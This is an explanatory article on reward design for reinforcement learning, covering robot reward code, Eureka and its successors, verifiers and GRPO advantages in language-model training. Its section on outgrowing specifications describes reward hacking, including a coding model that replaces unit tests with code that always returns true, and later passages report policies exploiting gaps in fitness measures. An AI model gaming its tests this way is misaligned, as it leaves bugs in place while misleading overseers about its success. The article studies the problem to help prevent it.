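# From robot reward code to programmatic verifiers in language-model reinforcement learning

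## Reward code, verifiers and what it means to outgrow them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system attempts a task, a program or a person gives the attempt a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a long time researchers wrote the scoring programs for robots by hand. Since 2023, language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, have written some of them too. Programs also score language models, a method that spread widely in 2024 and 2025. A checker compares a model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code against tests, and the result becomes the score.

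In both settings, the scoring program usually stays the same while the learner changes over thousands of rounds of training. A program that could separate good attempts from bad ones at the start may no longer do so at the end. There are clear cases of this in robotics. It is less settled how far the most capable language models have the same problem, and the answer depends on distinguishing a few things that are often all called "reward".

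### How reinforcement learning works

The policy is the system being trained, a function, usually a neural network, that takes in the current situation and assigns a probability to each possible next action. A robot's policy takes in joint angles and object positions and outputs motor commands many times a second. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same terms to a language model. The situation is the prompt plus the text written so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an attempt, or episode, is the whole response.

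Training repeats a loop. The policy makes many attempts, with enough randomness that they differ, and a reward function gives each attempt a number. An update then makes a small change to the network's parameters. In the methods that dominate language-model training, the direction and size of that change depend on the advantage, which is the reward an attempt earned minus a baseline that estimates what the policy normally earns in that situation. The update makes an attempt's actions more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

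The reward is the only information about the task's goal that enters the update. If a program gives a real repair and a fake one the same score, the update reinforces both equally.

### Shaped and outcome rewards

Suppose a robot arm has to open a cabinet. The simplest reward is 1 if the door is at least 80 degrees open when the attempt ends, and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, which depends only on the end result. It takes one line to write, but an untrained arm can learn almost nothing from it. An arm that moves at random hardly ever opens the door, so nearly every attempt scores 0 and the scores don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

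A shaped reward gives credit for partial progress. For the cabinet, the reward at each time step might be the sum of up to one point for how close the gripper is to the handle, some credit for the angle of the door, and a bonus once the door is fully open. Reward code is a program of this kind, which turns the robot's state and action into a number. With a shaped reward, even the first clumsy attempts get different scores, so the robot can improve by learning from the better ones.

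The same choice exists in programming, for example when a language model has to fix a bug. An outcome reward gives 1 if the repaired program passes every test and 0 if it fails any. A shaped reward could give the fraction of tests passed, or a little credit for code that runs. Language models can often learn without shaping. They have been trained on large amounts of text and code before reinforcement learning starts, so a few of their first attempts at a moderately hard bug succeed.

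Yang and colleagues argue that each component added in reward shaping gives the policy another way to exploit the reward, and that sparse rewards (those that arrive rarely, typically at the end) are harder to exploit because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. That seems right, though one badly written check can be enough to make an outcome reward exploitable.

### The reward and the measure of success

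Nobody wants a gripper near a handle for its own sake. The proximity term is worth having only if it leads to open cabinets, so judging it takes a second measure. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, a system in which a language model writes reward code for simulated robots, state this formally, with a definition they adapt from a 2010 symposium paper by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto. A reward design problem consists of:

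- a world M, meaning its states, the available actions, and the rules by which actions change states;
- a set of candidate reward functions, from which the designer picks one, R;
- a learning algorithm A, which takes R and returns a policy trained on it;
- a fitness function F, which gives any policy a single score for true success at the task.

The designer has to choose the reward R that maximizes F(A(R)), the score on F of the policy trained with R.

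F scores a particular learner after it has trained on R, rather than scoring R directly, so a reward can work for one learner and fail for another. Ma and colleagues note that the same reward can perform very differently when only the training settings change. In the cabinet example, F could be the 80-degree check, and R the shaped sum used to train the arm to pass it.

Training directly on F avoids the work of designing a reward, but it can produce lower fitness than training on a designed one. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) calls this option the fitness-based reward and illustrates the problem with a simulated animal on a six-by-six grid with two boxes. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes almost as soon as the box opens, so the animal must open the box and eat at the next step. Fitness is the number of meals. Among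 54,000 candidate reward functions, the best one rewarded meals and also scored the moment a box opened above most other moments when the animal was hungry. Animals trained on it learned to run back and forth between the two boxes. Animals trained on the best reward for meals alone mostly stayed beside one box and ate less. Under some other candidates, animals kept both boxes open even more of the time, at the expense of eating.

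So R can be a better training signal than F, but a badly designed R can increase the quantity it rewards while F falls. The designer can tell which has happened because F is measured separately.

### Verifiers, unit tests and rubrics

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, mostly returns to training on F. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, November 2024) introduced the name for the last training stage of a family of openly released language models. A verifier takes the prompt and the model's response and returns a fixed positive number (10 in the paper) if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. Training maximises that reward minus a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The roughly 30,000 prompts included maths problems, for which a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference, and instructions, for which a program checks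 a stated constraint. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the practice is older than the name. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, made the practice widely popular.

For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests. A unit test runs one piece of a program on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a test might give a sorting function 3, 1, 2 and require 1, 2, 3. The tests check only the inputs their author included, so a program that passes them may still fail on others.

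For tasks with no single right answer, a developer can write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one task. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give five points for advising emergency care, give two for asking about other symptoms, and subtract four for recommending a drug without a warning. A language model usually does the grading, so the answers are "verifiable" only in a loose sense. Yang and colleagues list known weaknesses of such graders, including a bias towards longer answers.

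The robot designer has two programs, R for training the policy and F for judging the result. In RLVR, one program usually does both. If the cabinet reward is flawed, R climbs while F stays flat, and anyone who plots both can notice. With only one program, a flawed verifier still produces a rising curve, and there is no second curve to compare it with. Finding the flaw then takes a measure from outside training, such as tests the policy never trained on, a different benchmark, or a person who reads the outputs.

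Verifiers can make two kinds of error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says RLVR avoids reward-model error and names only one remaining failure mode, false positives, which are incorrect outputs that pass the check. It omits false negatives, which are correct outputs that the verifier rejects. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) model both in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. For example, if the reference answer is 1/2 and the model writes 0.5, a checker that compares the two character by character gives a correct solution a score of 0.

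### The group-relative advantage

The update needs a baseline. Lambert and colleagues used an older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a second network to predict the reward. That network is typically about as large as the policy itself, so it costs a great deal of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, and according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) most RLVR systems now use it. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same prompt and compares them with each other. For attempt i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

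Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

With an outcome reward, every token in the attempt receives this same value, the useful steps and the useless ones alike.

Suppose two of eight attempts at fixing a bug pass the tests. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for each pass and 0.0625 for each failure. These average 0.1875 over the eight attempts, so the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. Each pass therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The two larger positive advantages balance the six smaller negative ones. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54.) Changing the reward for a pass to 10, or the reward for a failure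 to −1, does not change the advantages.

If all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, and GRPO adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as in the formula in *OR Else* (2026). The advantage is then 0 for all eight attempts, and their reward contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all eight fail.

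| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Advantages are zero when every answer in a group gets the same reward, and largest when all but one do. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because when nearly all answers are right, or nearly all wrong, the standard deviation is small and dividing by it inflates the advantage. This can amplify a verifier's mistakes. If the verifier correctly rejects seven answers and wrongly accepts an eighth, that wrong answer receives +2.65, the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. If it accepts seven correct answers and rejects an eighth for its formatting, that correct answer receives −2.65.

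### Three ways to outgrow a specification

A policy outgrows a specification, whether reward code or a verifier, when it improves so much that a reward that once helped no longer does. This can happen in three ways.

Saturation is the eight-passes case spread over a whole training set. A model training on a thousand school arithmetic problems might at first solve a typical problem in two attempts out of eight and learn quickly. Some weeks later, it solves nearly all of them in eight attempts out of eight. The answer checker is as accurate as ever, but its scores on those problems no longer help the model improve. *DAPO* (2025), a description of an open training system, notes that such prompts become more common as training goes on, so fewer prompts in each batch carry any signal. Saturation depends on both the policy and the tasks, so harder problems restore the signal even with the same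 checker.

Reward hacking means raising the trained reward while the intended objective stalls or falls. The forum post *Reward Function Design* gives a coding example in which a model is rewarded for passing unit tests but can replace them with code that always returns "true". The program then gets a perfect score with the bug still in it. A weak policy may never find this shortcut, but a stronger one that edits files freely may stumble on it once in a few thousand attempts. If the bug is too hard to fix honestly, that attempt is the only one in its group to be rewarded, and it receives the +2.65. Greater skill can therefore make reward hacking worse, even though it usually makes training easier. Harder tasks don't solve the problem, because they make honest solutions rarer and leave the shortcut as easy as before. The developer has to remove the shortcut, for instance by keeping the tests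 where the model cannot edit them.

The last way concerns shaped rewards, where a term can guide learning well in one phase and badly in the next. In the cabinet example, suppose the gripper can pull the door by its handle to 60 degrees but must then let go and push the door's inner edge to open it fully. The reward code gives 1 point per time step with the gripper at the handle, 0.5 with it at the inner edge, and a bonus of 10 for a fully open door. This example leaves out the credit for the door's angle. With 40 steps left, holding on earns 40 points, while letting go and opening the door fully earns 30 (20 for the steps at the inner edge plus the bonus), so the arm holds on and the door stays at 60 degrees.

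By the definition above, this also counts as reward hacking. The border between the two is not sharp, but they differ in how the problem arises and how to fix it. The arm needed the proximity term to find the handle, so the term was not a loophole, and removing it from the start would make things worse. Instead, it needs to shrink once the arm can grasp. A pure outcome reward has no such term, so most RLVR avoids this particular failure, though developers who add credit for answer format or response length bring back a little of the risk.

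One response to all three is co-evolution, in which the developer or a program revises the reward during training as the policy's behavior changes. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, used a learned model as its scorer and warned that an old scorer may not be enough to supervise the current policy as training progresses. Its iterative variant of GRPO therefore collects fresh outputs from the policy, continues training the scorer on them with a tenth of the older data mixed in, and then resumes training the policy against the new scorer. Reward code and unit tests are not updated by gradient descent, so a person or a model has to rewrite them.

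## Eureka: a language model writes and revises robot rewards

People who need a reward for a robot usually write one, train a policy on it, watch the result and adjust the code. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reported that 92% of the 24 expert practitioners surveyed had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. Eureka, by Ma and colleagues, automates this loop by having an early version of GPT-4 write and revise the reward code. GPT-4 is never retrained, so whatever the system learns about a task is stored in the reward code or the robot's policy.

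### The search, step by step

GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations. This code names the quantities a reward could use, such as fingertip positions or joint angles. A script removes the other source code to save money and keep the prompt within the model's limits. The rest of the prompt gives the same general advice for every robot, such as returning each component of the reward separately as well as the total, and not inventing variables. This advice includes no sample rewards or hints about the task.

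The search then repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs, each without reference to the others. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
2. PPO trains a new policy on each working program, for the full length of a normal training run.
3. The fitness function F scores the trained policies, and Eureka keeps the program behind the best one.
4. A script lists how each component of that program's reward changed over the course of training, along with F. GPT-4 receives the program, this list and some advice on reading it, and writes 16 revisions.

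F can show that a program failed, for example with a success rate of zero, but the list helps show why. If the reward for approaching an object rose during training while the reward for turning it stayed flat, the turning term probably needs work. The prompt advises GPT-4 to rescale, rewrite or drop any component whose value barely changes.

One search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task. Together, these produced up to 400 reward programs and as many training runs. A single search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

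Training so many policies is useful because it is hard to tell a good reward from a bad one by reading it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of methods like Eureka, shows one round of a Eureka search on a task where a robot arm must press a button. All eight reward programs in the round passed the check for errors, but the success rates of the policies they produced ranged from 0% to 89%.

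### A sample reward and its edits

Ma and colleagues illustrate the revisions with a reward for a five-fingered robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. Write e for the rotation error (0 when the object is aligned, 1 at most), d for the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, and ω for the object's speed of rotation. GPT-4 makes three kinds of edit:

| Edit | Before | After |
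|---|---|---|
| Change a constant | rotation term: exp(−20e) | exp(−30e) |
| Change the form of a term | distance term: d | exp(−10d), kept between 0 and 1 |
| Add a term | – | spin term: exp(−5(ω − 0.5)) if ω > 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| *Total reward* | rotation + distance | 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × spin |

The larger constant makes the rotation term fall faster as the error grows. At an error of 0.1, the term is 0.05 instead of 0.14, so more of the reward depends on precise alignment. The change to the distance term fixes a mistake in the first version, which added the raw distance and so gave a higher reward the farther the fingers were from the object.

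The new term has its own mistake. The code calls it an angular velocity penalty, which should discourage fast spinning, but it penalises slow rotation and barely penalises fast rotation. The spin term is close to 1 just above the threshold speed of 0.5, falls to 0.08 at a speed of 1, and is below 0.001 at a speed of 2.

GPT-4 added a penalty of the same form in a logged search with the same hand. The first program in that search rewarded only rotation, and its policy reached 9.29 successes in a row. With the penalty added, the next policy reached 10.43. Each score comes from a single training run, so the gain may be luck. Either way, Eureka doesn't depend on GPT-4 being right about why a reward works, because F ranks the programs by the policies they produce.

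### Results on 29 tasks

The test covered 29 simulated tasks and 10 robot bodies. Nine tasks came with the simulator, Isaac Gym, including balancing a pole on a cart, opening a cabinet and making a humanoid run. The other 20 came from a benchmark of two-handed manipulation tasks, such as throwing an object from one hand to the other or opening a pair of scissors. The benchmarks also supplied F, which is a check for success in the two-handed tasks and forward speed for the humanoid.

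Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with the shaped rewards that the benchmarks' designers had written, with training directly on F, and with an earlier language-model method called Language to Rewards. PPO trained every policy, with settings that the benchmarks' developers had tuned to make the human-written rewards work well. Each final reward got five fresh training runs. To put different tasks on one scale, the normalised score is

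(score of the method − score of training on F) / |score of the human reward − score of training on F|

A value of 0 means no improvement over training on F. If the human reward beats training on F, a value of 1 means matching the human reward.

According to the paper's summary, Eureka's rewards outperformed the expert ones on 83% of the tasks, with a mean normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to count ties as wins, because the detailed results put Eureka at or above human level on 24 of the 29 tasks (all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones). For the 52%, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3. Without that limit, a few very high scores, such as almost 12 for one of the cabinet rewards, would have dominated the mean.

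Two rounds of 16 programs, with the second round revised using feedback from the first, did better than 32 first attempts. When GPT-4 received only the history of F, without the separate reward components, the average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, and scores fell further on the more complex robots.

Eureka can also start from a human-written reward. On a task with a kettle and a bucket, the expert reward gave a success rate of 11%, and one round of revision raised it to 91%. The expert's program already measured the relevant distances, and GPT-4 mostly changed their scaling and weights. Ma and colleagues suspect that people are good at picking the quantities that matter and worse at combining them into a reward.

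In the comparison with human experts, the training settings favoured the human rewards. But each human entry was one program, while Eureka's was the best of up to 400, chosen using the same F later used to score it. The fresh training runs guard against one lucky result, but they can't show whether the winning reward suits the task in general or only this version of PPO.

### Rewards that fit only one learner

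Hand-designed rewards often have this problem. Booth and colleagues studied it in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, it cannot eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. True success is the number of steps, out of 200, that the agent spends not hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Discarding those that plainly rewarded the wrong thing left 5,196 candidates.

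They trained agents with different learning algorithms and settings and ranked the rewards by true success over all of training. The rankings were largely uncorrelated across setups. Some rewards that worked well with one discount factor, the setting that determines how much future reward counts, worked badly with another.

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for a simple grid world. Of these experts, 68% wrote a reward that was overfitted to the algorithm or settings they had chosen, and 53% wrote one whose best possible policy did not do the task. Experts typically scored each situation by how good it looked on its own, but the algorithm adds rewards up over time. The reward that kept the cabinet arm holding the handle has the same flaw.

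Automating trial and error doesn't remove this risk, and searching through 400 programs with a single version of PPO may increase it. Ma and colleagues also ran Eureka in a second simulator, MuJoCo, where the humanoid reached a forward speed of 7.68 with Eureka's reward and 5.92 with the official one. But GPT-4 wrote a new reward for that test, so the result doesn't show how a finished reward performs with a different learner.

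Booth and colleagues varied the algorithm and its settings but not the skill of the policy. Still, if how well a reward works depends this much on the learner, there is little reason to expect one reward to suit a policy equally well at the start and end of training.

### What Eureka changes and what it leaves alone

GPT-4 revises the reward only between training runs. Each revision replaces both the reward and the policy, so the search never adapts a reward to the current skill of a policy that is still learning. Later systems do change the reward within a run. F is part of the benchmark and never changes, and a simulated robot cannot edit the code that computes it. A reward program whose policy exploits a flaw in that program therefore scores low on F and loses to a better program.

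Unlike the other experiments, the pen-spinning experiment kept training a policy after its first task. A simulated hand had to twirl a pen through a set pattern for as many cycles as possible. Eureka first found a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and PPO trained a policy with it. The policy then trained with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin. Each time the hand reached one orientation, the simulator set the next as the target.

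The resulting policy completed many cycles in a row, while the first-stage policy and a policy trained on the sequence from scratch could not complete even one. The reward code could stay the same because it takes the target orientation as an input. The added difficulty came from the tasks, and making tasks harder also remedies saturation.

The humanoid experiment showed a limit of F, the fitness function. Ma and colleagues replaced F with a person who described each policy's behaviour to GPT-4 in ordinary words. One policy moved in squat jumps, the next walked like a duck with its torso low, and another hopped on one foot. While fixing the hopping, GPT-4 dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask GPT-4 to restore it.

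Afterwards, 20 students who had not worked on the project compared a video of the final policy with a video of the best one from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human feedback, although it ran a little slower. The comparison used only one pair of videos, but it suggests that forward speed left out something people cared about, such as a stable gait. Comparing the reward with F would not have revealed this, because the less popular policy scored higher on F.

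### Related systems from 2023 and 2024

Language to Rewards, by Wenhao Yu and colleagues (2023), gives the language model less freedom. One model fills in a template that describes the motion, and another turns the description into calls to reward functions that people wrote in advance. Ma and colleagues built their own version for the comparison and based its functions on parts of the human rewards where they could. For the Isaac humanoid, a reward consisting only of a target torso height, a target speed and a heading scored 0. The method performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but much worse on the more complex ones.

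*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses human feedback where Eureka uses the fitness function F. GPT-4 writes a reward from a compact description of the environment, a policy trains on it, and a user watches a video of the result and comments. Even without comments, the rewards matched or beat expert ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. In other cases, fewer than three rounds of comments raised the success rate from 0 to almost 100%. Comments can also clarify an instruction, such as which way up a four-legged robot should be when it lies down.

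DrEureka (2024) is aimed at real robots. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), it extends Eureka to automate domain randomisation, which varies simulation properties such as friction or mass so that the policy still works when reality differs from the simulator. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) lists DrEureka among the systems tested on real hardware and Eureka among the simulated ones. Eureka's own real-world evidence is a preliminary experiment with a hopping robot.

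### Where the method stands in 2026

Eureka now serves largely as a baseline for newer methods, many of which use a more elaborate search. *R^2E* (2026) calls Eureka a landmark, but assigns different roles to parallel calls of the language model instead of sampling the same prompt repeatedly. RF-Agent organises candidate rewards as a search tree.

Such refinements may not help much. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* implements 14 methods in one framework and compares six of them with equal training budgets. REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards instead of only the best one, was the strongest, and the other five were hard to tell apart. Of 30 design choices, only four clearly helped. Two of these were giving the language model a summary of the feedback and giving it a history of four turns, whereas Eureka keeps only the latest. Extra rounds brought diminishing returns,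 probably because later revisions mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms.

Other work tries to cut the cost. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, design rewards for a robot that has to cross a crowd, and they avoid a full training run for every candidate:

- They first apply each reward to recorded trajectories and check whether it ranks them sensibly, with successful ones at the top. This takes minutes and no training.
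- Small policies, trained for 8,000 steps each, then guide 16 rounds of revision.
- Full policies, trained for 10 million steps each, guide only the last three rounds.

The final reward gave a success rate of 93.2%, compared with 89.4% for an existing hand-designed reward and 86.7% for Eureka's. So Eureka's advantage over human designers did not carry over to this task, at least with the open language model that Zhao and colleagues used. Most of the improvement came from the stages that needed little compute, since the reward had already reached 92.9% before any full training run.

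The success rate in these results counts arrivals at the goal, so it doesn't measure how much time the robot spends in places that people are about to walk into. That share of time was nearly twice as large for the robot trained on the EvoNav reward as for the one trained on the hand-designed reward (ratios of 7.7 and 4.2). With Eureka's reward, the ratio was 7.3.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports more extreme cases. Two of its authors rated videos of trained policies. On a humanoid benchmark, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the official reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards or rock in place earned about as much. In a simulated care task, a robot that scored well at scratching an itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough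 to cause severe pain. The study had only two raters, but few people would disagree with them about these examples. None of these policies could alter the measure that scored it, but a search that trains many policies and keeps the highest scorers will also favour those that exploit gaps in the measure.

In Eureka, the benchmarks' designers wrote F, so it was independent of GPT-4. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a small Eureka-style search as a baseline, with two rounds of two candidates each and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the language model. There, the agent builds both the simulated environment and the evaluator before the search begins. The evaluation interface then stays fixed, as F did, but if the agent misunderstands the task, the same mistake can affect both the reward and the evaluator that should catch it.

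## Robot rewards that stop fitting as the policy improves

Eureka trains each policy from scratch on a single reward, so the same reward must help a robot arm that has never touched the cabinet handle and, thousands of updates later, an arm that can pull the door half open. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best reward changes as the policy improves, and whether switching rewards partway through a run helps.

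### Comparing rewards from the same checkpoint

If two robots train on different rewards, their policies soon differ, and a comparison halfway through can't separate what a reward does now from what it did earlier. RHYVE avoids this by copying a single learner:

1. A script saves a checkpoint, which contains the policy, the training algorithm's internal state and the critic. The critic is PPO's reward-predicting network.
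2. The script makes one copy for each candidate reward and trains each copy briefly on its own reward.
3. It scores all the copies on the same measure of task success.
4. It repeats the comparison to see whether the same reward keeps winning.

Because the copies start identical, any difference between their scores comes from the rewards or from chance. Wu and colleagues call a comparison informative if one reward wins at least three quarters of the repeats and the lower confidence bound on its lead is above 0.01.

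Their main test compared three hand-designed rewards on the simulated cabinet task, which Eureka also used. One was a dense (shaped) reward for early progress, another was a "task-faithful" reward that stays close to the real objective, and the third was an alternative for the later stage. The table shows which reward, here called A, B or C, won most often. A appears to be the dense one.

| Updates before copying | Copies trained for 50 updates | 100 updates | 200 updates | 400 updates |
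|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | A | A | A | A |
| 1,000 | C | B | B (informative) | B (informative) |
| 1,500 | C (informative) | C (informative) | B | B (informative) |
| 2,000 | C | C | B | B |

After 500 updates, A led every time, but by less than 0.02 and usually in only half of the repeats. A weak policy rarely reaches the situations in which the rewards differ, so the comparison detects little difference between them. By 1,000 updates, B had a clear lead, provided the copies trained for long enough.

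The lower half of the table fits less well with Wu and colleagues' conclusion that rankings become reliable once the policy is competent enough. After 1,500 updates, short comparisons reliably favoured C, but the longest one reliably favoured B. After 2,000 updates, none of the comparisons was informative.

### Switching rewards on the cabinet task

The main experiment compared fixed schedules, running each with the same eight random seeds. A seed is a number that determines a run's starting parameters and other random choices. The peak is the highest success score during training, and the final score is the score at the end of the run.

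| Schedule | Peak | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Task-faithful reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Dense reward for 50 steps, then task-faithful | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Dense reward for 100 steps, then task-faithful | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The dense reward helped only as a warm-up. Five runs that trained on it throughout had a mean peak score of 0.013. Extending the warm-up from 50 to 100 steps removed most of the gain in peak score.

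Results varied widely between seeds. With the task-faithful reward from the start, half of the runs peaked below 0.03, while two got above 0.6. With the 50-step warm-up, only one run peaked below 0.1, but the warm-up did worse than the direct approach on three of the eight seeds. A permutation test on the peaks gave p = 0.305, so a gap this large would appear about 30% of the time if the two schedules were equally good. The warm-up may mainly prevent runs that never start learning, though eight seeds are too few to be sure.

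Extra training explains part of the gap in peak scores. When Wu and colleagues gave the direct approach the additional steps that the checkpoint comparisons would have used, its peak rose to 0.339, but its final score stayed at 0.019. The warm-up's advantage therefore seems more robust at the end of training than at the peak.

Under every schedule, the final score was less than half of the peak, and the drop happened while the policy was training on the task-faithful reward. A poor fit between reward and task is therefore unlikely to explain all of the drop, and unstable training probably contributed.

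It is also unclear how the checkpoint comparisons led to a switch after 50 steps. The paper describes choosing schedules from comparisons on three seeds and then testing them on the other five, where the 50-step schedule peaked at 0.394. But the earliest comparison in the published grid comes after 500 updates. If steps and updates are the same unit, as the notation suggests, the switch happened 450 updates before that comparison.

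The result also comes from only one task. Every schedule reached the maximum score on a ball-balancing task, with or without a warm-up, and every schedule failed on a cube-stacking task. Wu and colleagues state that they don't claim a warm-up helps in general.

### Candidates written by a language model

The three rewards above were designed by hand. In a separate experiment with less compute, a language model wrote 105 reward programs for the cabinet task, and about 90% of them ran. Wu and colleagues formed two families of three candidates each, one with minimal filtering and one with light curation.

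In the minimally filtered family, the mean peak over eight seeds was 0.211 without a warm-up and 0.639 with a 50-step warm-up. In the lightly curated family, the corresponding peaks were 0.145 and 0.207. The winning reward changed during training in 50% of cases in the minimally filtered family and 87.5% in the curated one, but the curated family gained less from switching. Evidently, a change in the winning reward isn't enough to show that switching will help.

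For the curated family, using no warm-up did best on the three seeds used to choose a schedule. The paper reports the chosen schedule's peak on the other five seeds as 0.298 in one table and 0.125 in another.

The method is also less reliable with more candidates. With three or five candidate rewards for the cabinet task, the checkpoint comparisons picked the best one every time. With ten, they picked it only half the time and took over an hour and a half instead of about half an hour. Eureka writes 16 candidates per round, so another step would have to narrow them down first.

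Choosing rewards automatically during a run did worse than following a fixed schedule. Three simple selectors had mean peaks between 0.051 and 0.113, below even the direct approach. Some never switched rewards, and others switched too late or to the wrong one. The selectors were stand-ins for ORSO, an earlier system that selects among rewards during training. Wu and colleagues did not try to reproduce ORSO itself.

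### The cost of changing a reward mid-run

Changing the reward makes the critic's predictions out of date. Suppose the old reward gave about 40 points per attempt and the new one gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. The critic still predicts 40, so a success gets an advantage of −39 and a failure −40. Until the critic learns the new scale, even successes count as worse than expected.

The simplest option is a hard switch, which replaces the reward and leaves the critic to catch up. Another is to replace the critic with an untrained one, which removes the old predictions but also leaves the policy without a useful baseline for a while. Wu and colleagues compared them at three switch times, with eight seeds each:

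| Switch after | Hard switch, peak | Hard switch, final | New critic, peak | New critic, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.185 | 0.120 | 0.296 | 0.087 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.258 | 0.142 |
| 1,000 | 0.419 | 0.078 | 0.328 | 0.147 |

Training almost completely failed with a hard switch after 500 steps, but a hard switch after 1,000 steps gave the highest peak in the table. A new critic gave steadier results, although its outputs varied much more during training.

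A hard switch after 50 steps is nominally the same schedule that peaked at 0.389 in the main experiment, but here it peaked at 0.185, below the direct approach's 0.215. This discrepancy, which the paper doesn't explain, makes the size of the main result hard to trust. The final score of 0.120 is still well above 0.022.

GRPO avoids this particular cost. It has no critic, and its group baseline changes as soon as the verifier does.

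### Revising the reward and the policy together

Eureka keeps only the reward code between rounds. *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) presents ROSKA, a system that also keeps the policy. In each of five rounds, GPT-4o writes six new rewards, and ROSKA uses each one to continue training a policy derived from the best policy so far. If none of the six is an improvement, GPT-4o writes further batches based on the same earlier reward.

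The difficulty is that a policy which has settled on one reward can be slow to learn from another. ROSKA therefore mixes the old policy's parameters with random ones:

new starting policy = α × old policy + (1 − α) × random policy

The robot starts from scratch when α = 0, as in Eureka, and keeps everything it has learned when α = 1. For each new reward, a search procedure tries 12 values of α, starting with 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Each trial lasts 200 updates, because the difference between good and bad mixtures usually shows early. The best mixture then gets a full training run.

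Huang and colleagues also tested fixed values of α. The humanoid's score is its forward speed, and the hand's is its number of consecutive successes.

| Share of the old policy kept | Humanoid | Five-fingered hand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.24 | 9.56 |
| Half | 8.13 | 15.90 |
| All | 6.24 | 21.58 |
| Chosen by search for each reward | 9.10 | 24.34 |

When a reward changes, keeping the old policy can help or hurt. Keeping the whole policy more than doubled the hand's score, but it left the humanoid slower on average than one trained from scratch, and the humanoid's results varied much more between runs.

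Across six tasks, Huang and colleagues report that ROSKA achieved an average normalised improvement of 95.3% over Eureka with 89% as much training data. On the cabinet task, the human-written reward scored 0.10, Eureka 0.31 and ROSKA 0.85. As in Eureka, the researchers used the benchmarks' own success measures both to select the winners and to compute these scores.

ROSKA trains its final policy over several rounds, while Eureka trains each policy in a single run. Total data was similar, but ROSKA used more of it on one line of policies. ROSKA's gain could come from rewards that suit the current policy, or from training the same policy for longer. A fairer test of the rewards would train one policy for as long on the first round's best reward.

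*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, retrains from scratch for every reward and replaces Eureka's fitness function with human judges. Hazra and colleagues point out that Eureka's approach is circular, because anyone who can write a good fitness function could probably write a good reward too. In *REvolve*, people watch pairs of 30- to 40-second videos and choose the better behaviour. An Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, turns their choices into scores. GPT-4 then changes single components of well-rated rewards or combines components from two of them.

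A new group of judges rated the final policies on a simulated driving task. A human driver scored 1586, REvolve 1575, Eureka with human feedback 1499 and an expert-designed reward 1397. These results come from two seeds, because one search took roughly two weeks, with each of its seven generations taking about 50 hours on 16 A100 processors. This long training time helps explain the appeal of inheriting policies.

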